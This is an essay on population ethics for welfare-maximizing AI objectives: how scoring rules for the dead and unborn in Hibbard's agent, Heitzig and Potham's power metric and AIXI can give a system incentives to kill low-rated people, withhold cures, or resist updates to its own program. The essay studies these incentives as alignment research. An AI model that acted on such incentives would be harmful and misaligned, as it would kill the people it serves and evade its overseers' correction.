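# How welfare-maximizing AI objectives should value the dead, the unborn and those who no longer exist

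## Why must a welfare-maximizing AI put a value on people who do not exist?

In artificial intelligence, an *objective* is the function of outcomes that designers build or train a system to maximize. A chess program's objective might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A welfare-maximizing AI's objective would depend on how well people's lives go for them. Moral philosophers have long studied functions of this kind in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people exist, who they are and how well they live. An AI powerful enough to improve human welfare would face such choices, because it could also change which people exist, through medicine, food, war, contraception or killing. Its objective must therefore give some score to outcomes in which a particular person is dead or was never conceived.

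The question concerns welfare-maximizing objectives that researchers have proposed for AI systems more powerful than today's, and any system that comes to pursue one. Developers do not build today's language models around an explicit sum of human welfare. Anthropic wants its model Claude to be a good, wise and virtuous agent that uses judgment, and OpenAI gives its models a chain of command for choosing among conflicting instructions. However, *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger language models have preferences closer to those of an agent with a single utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), though not necessarily one about welfare. This makes the possibility that a system will come to pursue a welfare-maximizing objective look less remote.

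People disagree about whether anyone should want such an objective. AI Frontiers' opinion piece *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people in AI development lean toward maximizing total wellbeing, and that this goal could call for replacing humans with happier machines. Its evidence on how common the view is seems weak, because it relies on one researcher's estimate and on personal ties between prominent people.

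### From welfare levels to a score

In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, a program receives a numerical reward as it acts and learns a policy (a mapping from situations to actions) that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that this has the same logic as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most utility. The comparison seems right about maximizing but less right about what is maximized, because a reward can represent anything, including chess wins. The ethical choices are what the reward should measure and, if it measures human welfare, how to combine many people's welfare into one number.

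A *welfare level* is a number for how well a person's life, or a stretch of it, goes for that person. Suppose Ana's is 8, Ben's is 5 and Cal's is 2. The simplest method is to add them, which gives 15. Dividing by the number of people gives the average, 5. A designer who cares only about the worst-off can use the minimum, 2. A compromise is to apply a concave function, which rises more slowly as welfare increases, to each level and add the results. With square roots, the total is about 6.48. One extra unit for Cal raises that total by 0.32, while the same unit for Ana raises it by 0.17, so the AI gives priority to Cal but still counts gains to Ana. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considered the average, the minimum and a concave version for one proposed agent and chose the concave one.

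When the same three people exist in every outcome, these methods disagree only about who should get what. Suppose the AI can give either 3 more units to Ana or 2 more to Cal. The sum and the average favour Ana, while the minimum and the sum of square roots favour Cal. The sum and the average must agree here because the sum is always three times the average, and Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) note in *Population Ethics* that the two agree whenever the outcomes contain equal numbers of people. In such cases, nobody has to decide what value to enter for a missing person.

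That changes once the AI's actions affect deaths and births, as the actions of a system with much influence will. Broome points out in *The value of living longer* that changing the length of people's lives generally also changes the number of births, because people tend to have fewer children as death rates fall. An AI in charge of a health service would therefore affect both when people die and how many are born, even if its instructions never mentioned population.

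### What to enter for a missing person

People fall into three groups, depending on what the AI can do about their existence. The first group have already died when it acts. Leaving aside the view that later events can harm the dead, nothing can now change how their lives went, so if the AI adds up everyone's welfare, they contribute the same amount to every outcome and don't affect how the outcomes compare. The second group will exist whatever the AI does, and includes everyone alive today and any future person whose birth does not depend on its choices. The third group exist in some of the available outcomes but not in others, such as a child whom a couple will have only if housing gets cheaper.

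Cal is alive, so in every outcome he will have existed, and the AI can change only how long and how well he lives. But under an objective that covers only next year, Cal exists in one outcome and not in another, just like the possible child. The two absences are not obviously alike. According to *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023), the most widely accepted view is that death harms someone to the extent that her life would have been better had she not died then. This comparison requires a life, and if the couple never conceives, there is arguably no one whose life went worse.

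In either case the missing person's welfare level is blank, which is different from a low number. Broome's notation marks the blank with a non-numerical symbol so that nobody mistakes it for a zero. An AI that maximizes a numerical score still has to handle the blank, usually in one of three ways. The *exclusion rule* drops the person from the counted group, the set of people whose welfare levels enter the objective. The *zero rule* keeps the person in the group and enters 0 as their welfare level. The *floor rule* keeps the person in and enters a fixed negative value, such as −10.

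People tend to adopt exclusion without noticing, as when they average over a database of living patients or rely on ordinary poverty statistics. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007) observed that under all the commonly used measures, the death of a poor person reduces poverty, even when poverty was the cause. An AI told to reduce the poverty rate would therefore count that death as progress. One solution is to keep the prematurely dead in the figures and assign them an income. This works, but someone has to choose the income, and Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) found that the effect on measured old-age poverty in 11 European economies varied with that choice.

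The three rules give the scores below for Ana, Ben and Cal. Cal's welfare is 2 in the upper half, which is a poor life but still of some value to him, and −3 in the lower half, which is a life that is bad for him on balance.

| | Cal lives | Cal dies, exclusion | Cal dies, zero | Cal dies, floor of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal at 2: sum | 15 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Cal at 2: average | 5 | 6.5 | 4.33 | 1 |
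| Cal at 2: minimum | 2 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Cal at −3: sum | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Cal at −3: average | 3.33 | 6.5 | 4.33 | 1 |
| Cal at −3: minimum | −3 | 5 | 0 | −10 |

If Cal's welfare is 2 and the AI excludes the dead, his death raises the average from 5 to 6.5 and also raises the minimum, although nobody is better off. If the AI keeps him in the group at zero, the average of the three falls to 4.33 and the sum falls from 15 to 13. But if Cal's welfare is −3, the zero rule raises the sum from 10 to 13 when he dies. Only counting him at the floor of −10 makes his death a loss, with the sum falling from 10 to 3. If Cal is in the last weeks of a painful illness and wants to die, one might think the zero rule is right and the floor is wrong. If he is having a terrible year and would recover, the zero rule gives an appalling answer, at least for an AI that considers only that year. Cal's welfare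 could be −3 in either case, so that number alone does not distinguish them.

If the objective assigns a value *v* to a dead person, and Cal's welfare while alive is *w*, then his death changes the sum by *v* − *w*. The value a designer chooses for the dead is therefore also the welfare level below which the AI scores higher if a person dies. If Cal's welfare is −3, his death lowers the score when *v* is −10 but raises it when *v* is −2.

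A welfare-maximizing AI must put a value on people who do not exist because it compares outcomes by their scores, and any score for an outcome without Cal implies a value for his absence. Excluding him from the calculation has the same effect as entering whatever number leaves the others' score unchanged. Under the sum, that number is 0. Under the minimum, it is any number from 5 upward. Under the average, it is 6.5, since 8, 5 and 6.5 average to 6.5. Excluding the dead from an average can therefore amount to assigning them a very high level of welfare.

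For a plain sum, then, exclusion and zero are the same rule, because adding 0 changes nothing. For a sum of transformed levels, they coincide only if the function gives 0 at 0, and a designer can break this condition by accident. Suppose a designer wants the concave version but some people have negative welfare, so she uses the square root of *w* + 4 to keep the roots real. The function now gives 2 at a welfare level of zero. Cal, at −3, contributes the square root of 1, which is 1. If he dies, exclusion removes that 1 and the score falls, while the zero rule replaces it with 2 and the score rises. Adding the 4 has made the two rules disagree about killing Cal.

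### Moment by moment, or life by life

The table describes a single moment, but an AI that plans ahead must also add up welfare over time. It can do this in two orders. *Snapshot scoring* combines the welfare of everyone in the counted group at each moment, then adds up the moments. *Whole-life scoring* first gives each person who ever lives one value for their entire life, then combines those values. Snapshot scoring is a natural fit for reinforcement learning, where reward arrives step by step.

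When the AI averages welfare across people, the order of calculation can reverse which outcome scores higher. Suppose each welfare level holds for a year, the AI plans for two years, and Cal, back at 2, may die at the end of the first. Snapshot scoring with exclusion gives yearly averages of 5 and 5 if he lives, a total of 10, and 5 and 6.5 if he dies, a total of 11.5, so the AI scores higher if he dies. Under whole-life scoring, Ana's two years are worth 16 and Ben's 10, while Cal's life is worth 4 if he survives and 2 if he doesn't. Cal stays in the count either way because he existed, so the average life is worth 10 if he lives and 9.33 if he dies, and the AI scores higher if he lives. A plain sum is 30 if he lives and 28 if he dies, in whichever order one adds.

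Broome thinks the snapshot order is mistaken for a deeper reason. He compares two populations in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all at the same constant welfare, but people in one population live twice as long. Every snapshot of one matches the snapshot of the other, so snapshot scoring ranks the two as equal, yet longer lives seem better. Broome uses a second case to argue against fixing this by counting a person's lifespan as part of her welfare at each moment. In one population everyone lives two years; in another, a quarter of the people live three years and the rest live one. Two people are alive at any time in both, and their lifespans always total four years, so the snapshots match again. But the average life lasts two years in the first population and one and a half in the second, where each long-lived person appears in more snapshots than each short-lived one.

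The strength of this argument depends on how firmly one believes that a long life is better than several short ones of the same total length. Broome grants that a hard-headed person can deny this claim, and that the denial could have some philosophical basis, though he finds it implausible. Anyone who judges populations only by adding up welfare across all time must also deny it, because the total is the same for both populations in each of Broome's pairs.

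### Where the scale puts zero

When the population is fixed, the choice of zero on a welfare scale doesn't affect which action is best, because adding 5 to everyone's level raises the total for three people by 15 in every outcome. But when outcomes differ in how many people they contain, the same change adds 15 to an outcome with three people and only 10 to an outcome with two, so it acts as a bonus of 5 for each person who exists.

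Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Subtracting 5 from the welfare of Ana, Ben and Cal leaves them at 3, 0 and −3. Only the scale has changed, not their lives. But the sum was 15 with Cal and 13 without him, and now it is 0 with him and 3 without him. An AI that maximizes the sum had a reason to keep Cal alive and now has a reason to kill him. Under exclusion, the average and the minimum avoid this problem, because a constant shifts them equally in every outcome that has anyone in it. Under the zero rule, they avoid it only if the designer shifts the number entered for the dead by the same amount.

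For a plain sum, the floor rule is equivalent to this same shift. Entering −10 for each missing person on a fixed list ranks outcomes the same way as leaving out the missing and adding 10 to the level of everyone who exists. If Cal is at −3, his death lowers the total by 7 under the floor rule, because his entry falls from −3 to −10. Under the shift he counts as −3 + 10 = 7, so his death also lowers the total by 7. All three rules therefore differ only in where they put zero when welfare is summed.

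In *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) define neutrality as the level that separates lives worth living from lives not worth living. Below it, a rational, fully informed and self-interested person would prefer not to have that life's experiences. They note that a sum of utilities is classical utilitarianism only if zero marks neutrality. In their counterexample, each person's utility is measured by income, so zero means no income, but a life needs some positive income to be worth living. Adding a person whose income is positive but below neutrality therefore raises the sum. An AI that used income, or any other proxy whose zero isn't set at neutrality, would make the same mistake. The measurement problem is general. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999)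 shows that avoiding impossibility results takes more demanding assumptions about what one can measure and compare when populations vary than when they are fixed.

That information is hard to obtain. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects surveys that try to locate the neutral point on 0-to-10 wellbeing scales. The estimates range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. If the three welfare levels are answers on such a scale, and the AI subtracts the neutral point from each before adding them, the choice of estimate determines whether the AI counts Cal's death as an improvement.

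| Neutral point | Ana, Ben, Cal after subtraction | Sum if Cal lives | Sum if Cal dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom of the scale) | 8, 5, 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 0.56 (lowest estimate) | 7.44, 4.44, 1.44 | 13.32 | 11.88 |
| 2 (the figure cited in UK Treasury guidance) | 6, 3, 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2.82 (average estimate) | 5.18, 2.18, −0.82 | 6.54 | 7.36 |
| 5 (middle of the scale) | 3, 0, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6.05 (highest estimate) | 1.95, −1.05, −4.05 | −3.15 | 0.90 |

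At the highest estimate Ben is below the line as well, and the sum is largest, at 1.95, with only Ana left alive.

Much of the spread seems to come from the wording of the question. The lowest figure is from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who were asked where on a ladder life becomes worse than dying. The highest is from 101 people, probably in Britain, who were asked at what level an extra year would be minimally acceptable. The largest survey, of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK, produced 2.39 and 2.54 for two versions of its question. This is some reason to favour the middle of the range, but the survey's scale mixed several definitions of wellbeing. Theory does not settle the matter either. Dupret and Plant note that 5 is a principled choice for life satisfaction, since someone neither satisfied nor dissatisfied plausibly has a welfare of zero, but that it makes extending the lives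 of a great many actual people count as a harm. Putting the neutral point at 0 means that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. No number in between has a theoretical justification.

The choice of neutral level matters even when nobody is below it. Thirty more years at 7 out of 10 are worth 60 units if the neutral level is 5 and 150 if it is 2, so an AI would split a budget between saving lives and improving them very differently under the two levels.

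There may also be two zero points to find. *Weighing Lives*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Broome's book of that name, describes one level at which it is neither better nor worse for a person to go on living, and another at which it is neither better nor worse to add a whole life to the population. Blackorby and his co-authors call the second a *critical level*. In the formula that Chappell and colleagues give, critical-level theories subtract this level from each person's lifetime welfare before adding. If the critical level is zero, the theory is the total view, on which the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare. The total view implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a small and very happy one, a result that the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. A snapshot sum has only one constant to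 set, and it has to serve for both deaths and births. Whole-life scoring can treat them separately, with a zero inside each life to settle whether Cal is better off with another year, and an amount subtracted for each new life to settle whether the world is better with another person in it.

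## What happens when the dead are dropped from the count?

If an objective adds up everyone's welfare, dropping the dead has the same effect as counting their welfare as zero. If it uses the average or the minimum instead, dropping them can make a death raise the score, as Cal's case showed. An objective that penalizes each person's shortfall from an ideal has the same fault.

If an AI's objective leaves out the dead, its score can rise when someone dies. Two published designs illustrate the problem. In Hibbard's design, an AI maximizes people's ratings of possible futures. Hibbard saw the problem and chose a rule for the dead to avoid it. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's design maximizes a measure of human power, calculated for a fixed set of people. If that set could change and the AI dropped the dead, almost any death would count as an improvement.

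### How Hibbard's agent scores a future

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 conference paper by Hibbard, proposes a design with two stages. In the first stage, an agent only observes. It learns a statistical model of the world, including a model of each person, partly from conversations between people and a large number of simpler agents that each talk to one person. In the second stage, another agent uses the model to choose actions. The paper won a prize for AI safety work, but Hibbard wrote in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) that people have since largely forgotten it. Nobody could build the agent exactly as specified, because computing the equations exactly would take more resources than the universe contains. But the equations specify what happens to the score when someone dies.

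The acting agent scores a possible future by showing it to the modelled people as a kind of interactive film and asking each of them for a number between 0 and 1. The shared range works like one person, one vote, since nobody can add more than 1 or less than 0 to the total. This is a form of snapshot scoring, because the agent repeats the process for each future time step and adds up the results, discounting later steps.

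Hibbard considers three ways of combining the ratings at a given step:

- Equation 7.11 takes the average over a list of people that the designers can draw up when they create the agent.
- Equation 7.14 takes the minimum. This follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities should be of greatest benefit to the least well-off.
- Equation 7.15, the version Hibbard chose, averages a concave function of the ratings. Hibbard compares this to progressive taxation.

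The book does not pick a concave function, but f(x) = x(3 − x)/2 meets its conditions. It rises from 0 at a rating of 0 to 1 at a rating of 1. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cal rate a future at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and that Ana's and Ben's ratings stay the same if Cal dies.

| | Cal lives | Cal dies, exclusion | Cal dies, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (7.11) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Minimum (7.14) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
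| Concave average (7.15) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

### Why a low rating becomes dangerous

Dropping Cal raises the average from 0.6 to 0.75, although Ana and Ben are no happier than before. Hibbard avoids simply removing the dead because the agent might then choose actions that cause the deaths of people who give low ratings. If Cal stays on the list at zero, the average falls to 0.5. Since ratings can't go below 0, a death then can't raise the average unless it also raises other people's ratings.

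The concave version has the same problem when the dead are excluded. It gives priority to Cal while he is alive, but his transformed rating is still below the average of the three, so dropping him raises the score.

Once Cal is gone, the agent also has an incentive to kill Ben. The average is then 0.75, and Ben's rating is 0.6, so killing him raises the score to 0.9. Under either the average or the minimum, the agent keeps gaining from killing until only the people who give the highest rating are left.

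The survivors might hate living in such a world and rate it lower, which would reduce or reverse the rise in the average. Suppose *n* people have an average rating of *m*, Cal's rating is *w*, and his death lowers everyone else's ratings by a total of *g*. The new average is (*nm* − *w* − *g*)/(*n* − 1), which is higher than *m* if and only if *g* is less than *m* − *w*, the gap between the old average and Cal's own rating. That threshold is 0.3 here, and it does not depend on the size of the population.

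If Cal has four relatives who would each lower their rating of the future by 0.1, the total loss is 0.4 and the agent has no reason to kill him. If a million people would hear of the killing and each lower their rating by 0.001, the loss is 1,000. But if Cal lives alone and his death would look natural, the loss may be close to zero. Hibbard thinks it reasonable to expect that people in the aggregate will give low ratings to catastrophic futures when they visualize them. That seems right for mass killing, but these ratings give much less protection to isolated people whose deaths few would notice.

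Hibbard also remarks that someone who gives every future the same rating, however low, has no effect on what the agent does. This holds when the average covers a fixed list of people, because the same number goes into every score, but not when the dead are excluded. A person who rates everything at 0.1 then pulls down the average of every future in which they are alive, so the agent gains by choosing one in which they are dead. The ratings record how people judge what they see, not how well their lives go, so the people in danger may just be hard to please rather than badly off.

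### Why no entry works for the minimum

Using the minimum raises another problem. Suppose Cal, who gives the lowest rating, is terminally ill, and the agent's model predicts he will die soon. The designer has to enter some value for him in the futures where he is dead.

In all of those futures, the minimum can't rise above Cal's entry. If the entry is 0, nothing the agent does for Ana or Ben can raise the minimum, so the agent has no reason to help them. If the entry is Cal's last rating, 0.3, the agent would stop Ben from falling below 0.3 but would gain nothing by raising him above it. Any higher entry, such as 0.5, lets the minimum rise above 0.3, and dropping Cal lets it rise to 0.6. Either way his death improves the score, so an agent that could cure him has a reason not to.

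In a large population someone is always about to die, so the freeze would be almost permanent. Hibbard gives this dilemma as one reason for preferring the concave average, under which the agent still gains by helping the living even when the dead count as zero. Another reason is that inconsolably dissatisfied people would also keep the minimum low whatever the agent did. There is also the political objection that even the most progressive societies don't help only their worst-off members.

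Rawls is not to blame for this, because equation 7.14 leaves out his first principle. That principle gives each person an equal right to basic liberties, which presumably rules out killing people to improve the position of the worst-off.

### Predicted deaths, actual deaths and present selves

A safer way to drop the dead is for the agent to keep Cal on the list while he is alive, even when it evaluates futures in which he has died. It would remove him only after his actual death, before it starts working out its next action. While he lives, the agent compares all futures using the same three names, so his death in one future doesn't shorten the list for that future alone. After he dies, it uses the remaining two names for every future, and none of its actions can change that.

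Hibbard accepts that this procedure would not lead the agent to cause deaths, but rejects it because it creates a conflict between the agent's current objective and its program. The agent chooses actions that score well on today's list, but its program will replace that list. Judged by today's list, the replacement is a loss, because tomorrow's agent will pursue something slightly different. Hibbard worries in general that an agent with this kind of conflict may act to delete the updates from its program. Entering zero for the dead means that the list need not change when someone dies, although Hibbard wants other updates to the objective as humanity changes.

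Removing people from the count after they die is also safe only if the agent ignores how the removal affects its later scores. An ordinary reinforcement learner would not ignore this. If its reward at each step is the average rating of everyone then alive, it can learn from experience that the reward rises after dissatisfied people die.

In Hibbard's basic design, the zero has less effect than one might expect because it applies only when the model predicts that a person will be dead at the moment of *rating*, which equation 7.13 sets in the present. Hibbard did this so that the agent could not raise its score by altering people to make them easier to please, since changing Cal tomorrow has no effect on what Cal thinks today. Cal's present self therefore also rates the futures in which he is dead. If he has already died when the rating takes place, the zero adds the same amount to every future.

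For people alive now, the basic design uses their own ratings of futures in which they are dead, rather than excluding them or assigning them zero or a floor. If Cal wants to live and gives 0.05 to a future without him, his death lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.52. If he is in pain and gives that future 0.8, his death raises the average to 0.77, which may be the right answer if he wants to die. But he might also give it 0.8 because his children do well in it, without agreeing that anyone may kill him to bring it about. The modelled Cal explores only a short interval at the end of each future, so he could learn that he is dead there without learning how he died.

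In a later chapter, Hibbard also has people's later selves rate events, to check whether an action raised the ratings by changing the raters. If ratings from after the action are higher than ratings from before it, the action can fail the check and score zero. Dropping a dissatisfied person who has died raises the later average, so the killing could fail the check. Entering zero for that person instead lowers the later average, so the killing passes. The main score then protects Cal, because it still uses the rating he gave before the action.

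### Measuring power instead of satisfaction

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, doubt that an AI can reliably learn what people want, arguing that human goals change and that observation can't determine them. They propose that an AI should instead increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) reworks the theory and derives the objective from axioms, meaning conditions that the measure must satisfy. Power is not the same as welfare, but the 2026 paper is inspired by the capability approach to welfare and uses methods from welfare economics to combine people's levels of power.

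The calculation starts with one person. A goal is any condition of the world that the person might want. For each goal, the AI estimates the chance that it will come about if the person pursues it, with a discount for delay. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. Squaring makes two certain outcomes count for more than two that each have a 50% chance. The result, *I*, is the person's power in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of *k* outcomes for certain has log₂ *k* bits, so 1 bit is a free choice between two outcomes and 2 bits is a free choice among four.

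The AI then combines everyone's power at a given moment into present aggregate power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people, and the positive number ξ sets how strongly the measure favours those with little power. If ξ is 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, one with 1 bit adds 1/2, and one with 2 bits adds 1/4. The sum measures disempowerment, and the AI tries to keep it small because the minus sign means that a larger sum gives a lower score.

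Nine axioms lead to this formula. The early ones are fairly standard. P depends only on how much power each person has, not on who they are. It rises whenever anyone's power rises. If some people have the same power in two situations, how much they have doesn't affect which situation is better. For any given number of people, these conditions make P a function of a sum with one term per person, but they allow a different formula for two people than for three.

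An axiom called "disempowerment focus" removes that freedom. It requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged. Heitzig and Potham adopt it because they worry mainly about people losing power, so they want the most powerful to have little weight, and none in the limit. The axiom links groups of different sizes, so the same formula must apply to all of them, and each person's term must approach zero as their power grows without limit. Because the term must also rise with power, it approaches zero from below. It is therefore negative for anyone with limited power, so every actual person lowers the score.

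The other axioms determine the exact shape. One requires that discounting everyone's capabilities equally leave the ranking unchanged. Combined with that axiom, either of two conditions yields the exponential form. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The second is that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. The last axiom, which requires that one person's power in two unrelated situations add up, yields the logarithm.

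With a fixed population, the formula protects weak people very strongly. Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and ξ is 1, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If the AI takes away Ben's last choice, his term rises from 1/2 to 1. His term now equals the whole original sum, so no increase in Ana's power can make up for his loss. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights.

### What happens when the set of people changes

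Both papers hold the set of people fixed. The calculation below applies their formulas to a changing population, which neither paper does, with ξ = 1. The last column gives the reward from the 2025 paper, which raises the same sum to a power (1.1, as in that paper's experiment) and negates the result.

| People in the sum | Sum | P (2026) | Reward (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, 2 bits each | 0.5 | 1 | −0.47 |
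| Ana only; Ben has died and the AI drops him | 0.25 | 2 | −0.22 |
| Ana at 2 bits; Ben has died and stays in at 0 bits | 1.25 | −0.32 | −1.28 |
| Ana, Ben and a new person, 2 bits each | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.73 |
| Nobody | 0 | infinite | 0 |

If the AI leaves the dead out of the count, Ben's death raises P from 1 to 2. If Ben lives and a third person is born with as much power as Ana and Ben each have, P falls from 1 to 0.42. An empty world has the highest score, because nobody in it lacks power.

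In section 1's example, excluding Cal from the average had the same effect as counting him at the average of the others. Here, excluding Ben has the same effect as giving him unlimited power. The exclusion rule therefore endangers everyone under this objective, whereas under an average it endangers only people who are below the average.

When *n* people have *I* bits each and ξ is 1, P is *I* − log₂ *n*. Doubling the population lowers P by one bit, so everyone would need twice as many options to keep P unchanged. P is about −31 for eight billion people with 2 bits each, but 2 for a sole survivor with 2 bits.

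Dropping the dead from the count also reverses the protection for people with little power. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each, no gain to Ana can justify taking away Ben's last choice. But if the AI kills Ben and stops counting him, P rises from 0 to 1. The less power a person has, the more P rises when they die, because a person with 0 bits adds as much to the sum as four people with 2 bits each.

Two features of the design offer only limited protection against this. People depend on one another, so Ben's death could reduce Ana's power, but if both start at 2 bits, P falls only if Ana loses more than one bit, or more than half of her options. Heitzig and Potham also have the AI choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, partly to limit the damage if the measure misses something important. But with the setting from the 2025 experiment, an action that is better by one bit in the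 long run is 32 times as likely as the alternative.

Whole-life scoring does not help either, although it did in the two-year example with averages. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a version that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then combines the lifetimes. The formula for a lifetime has the same shape as the formula for a population, so each moment of limited power lowers a person's score. If the remaining parameters are 1 and the discount is negligible, two years at 2 bits give a lifetime power of 1 bit and a single year gives 2 bits, so the shorter life scores higher if the AI leaves out the years after death.

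In population ethics terms, disempowerment focus sets the critical level at infinity, so no amount of power is enough for a new person to improve the score. A designer could set it at 1 bit, for example, by giving each person the term 1/2 − 2^(−I) and adding up the terms. For a fixed population, this ranks the situations at any one moment exactly as P does, because it adds the same constant for each person. But Ben's death at 2 bits would now lower the total by 1/4, and a birth at 2 bits would raise it by 1/4. Good behaviour with a fixed population is therefore no evidence for one critical level over another. A drawback of the change is that the logarithm no longer works, because the total can now be positive or negative.

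The problem can also arise without the disempowerment focus axiom. The 2025 paper doesn't have that axiom and uses the negative exponential to express aversion to inequality, but its reward still goes up when the AI drops a dead person from the count, because every person's term is below zero.

Heitzig and Potham do not recommend dropping the dead in either paper, and the incentive does not arise while the set of people stays fixed. They also name population ethics as an open issue in both papers. According to the 2025 paper, such problems might arise "in very large contexts", as with any other approach to alignment, and according to the 2026 paper, they are likely there. But the example in the table needs only two people, so the problem could appear in any deployment that lasts long enough for someone to die. The 2025 experiment could not have revealed it because there was only one simulated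 human, in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way.

### How much power does a dead person have?

If we keep Ben in the set and assume his power is 0 bits after he dies, his death lowers P from 1 to −0.32, which seems to solve the problem. But the AI would calculate his power from its model of the world, and the calculation counts a goal as reached whoever brings it about. Ben's possible goals can still come true after death removes his actions from the model, so the result may not be 0.

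In the 2025 version, Ben might face four possible outcomes, each of which would fulfil a different one of his possible goals. While he is alive and free to choose among them, he has 2 bits. If he is dead and one outcome is certain, the goal it fulfils has a chance of 1 and the others have none, which gives 0 bits. If he is dead and all four outcomes are equally likely, the squared chances add up to 1/4, which gives −2 bits. In that last case, with Ana still at 2 bits, P would be about −2.09.

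So the penalty for Ben's death depends on how uncertain the future is, which has nothing to do with him. If there are *k* equally likely outcomes, his power is −log₂ *k* and he adds *k* to the sum. With a thousand outcomes, one dead man counts as much as 4,000 living people with 2 bits of power each. The AI could then raise its score more by making the future predictable than by doing anything for the living.

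The 2026 version avoids negative values by requiring that every state of the world fulfil at least one of a person's possible goals. The present state therefore fulfils at least one of Ben's goals with a chance of 1, so his power cannot fall below 0, but it can be well above 0. Suppose he has three other possible goals, that the harvest comes in, that the town finishes its bridge and that his daughter graduates, and all three are certain to happen soon without him. His squared chances add up to nearly 4, so he has almost 2 bits, about as much as Ana. If Ben were alive, these goals would be fulfilled too and he could also make his own choices, so his death still tends to lower the score, but perhaps by very little. A designer who wants the dead to count as having no power would have to write that into the objective separately.

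## What happens when death counts as zero?

If nobody's welfare can fall below zero, counting the dead as zero gives an AI no direct reason to kill anyone. Hibbard's ratings meet this condition because they run from 0 to 1. Many welfare scales include negative values, and on those, counting the dead as zero protects only people whose welfare is above zero.

Who is above zero depends on where the scale sets the neutral point. Subtracting 6, which is close to the highest survey estimate of that point, puts Ana at 2, Ben at −1 and Cal at −4. Their total welfare is then −3 if all three live and 2 if the AI kills Ben and Cal. Subtracting 9 would put all three below zero, and the AI would then score highest, at 0, if everyone were dead.

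An AI that plans ahead compares zero with Cal's total future welfare rather than his present welfare. If he faces one year at −4 and then two years at 5, the total is 6 and the AI keeps him alive. But if the AI gives each year half the weight of the year before, the total is −4 + 2.5 + 1.25 = −0.25, and his death raises the score. Heavy discounting therefore endangers people who are going through a temporary bad period.

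### An agent's own death

The clearest formal results on counting death as zero concern the agent's own death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones and maximizes expected reward. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

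At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. In an ordinary model, the probabilities of the possible percepts add up to 1. AIXI's models include programs that may never produce another percept, and no algorithm can exclude them all, so the probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose that after some action the only two possible percepts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no more percepts can take no more actions.

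Another way to model death is as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected reward, provided the absorbing state has a reward of zero. The proof moves the missing 0.1 probability to a new "death percept" with reward 0. This adds terms to the expected total reward, but each is a probability multiplied by 0, so every policy keeps the same value. An agent whose model stops at death therefore behaves as if someone had set the reward for death to zero.

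Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0, so subtracting 1 from every reward can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. In the standard setting, where probabilities add up to 1, the same subtraction doesn't change behaviour.

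### From the agent to the people it scores

An AI that adds up human welfare does a similar calculation for each person. Cal's future welfare is a series of numbers, like the agent's future rewards, and the series ends when he dies. If the AI adds nothing to the total for him after that, his death counts as zero, even if nobody chose that value. Leaving aside effects on other people, the AI then has a reason to keep him alive if all his future welfare levels are positive, and to kill him if they are all negative.

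The analogy is imperfect because an agent's own death ends its entire score, while Cal's death ends only his contribution to the AI's score. The agent therefore has to weigh all its future rewards together, but the AI can decide person by person. It gains by killing Cal even if Ana and Ben are happy enough to keep the total well above zero.

If the AI maximizes the reward it will receive, shutting itself down is worth 0. On the shifted scale, that is better than the −3 it gets from leaving Ana, Ben and Cal alone, but worse than the 2 it gets from killing Ben and Cal. If it instead maximizes welfare in the world, including welfare it can no longer measure, shutting down does nothing for Cal and has no special value. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They accept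 that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. If the negative rewards were human welfare levels, the same device would give the AI a reason to kill people.

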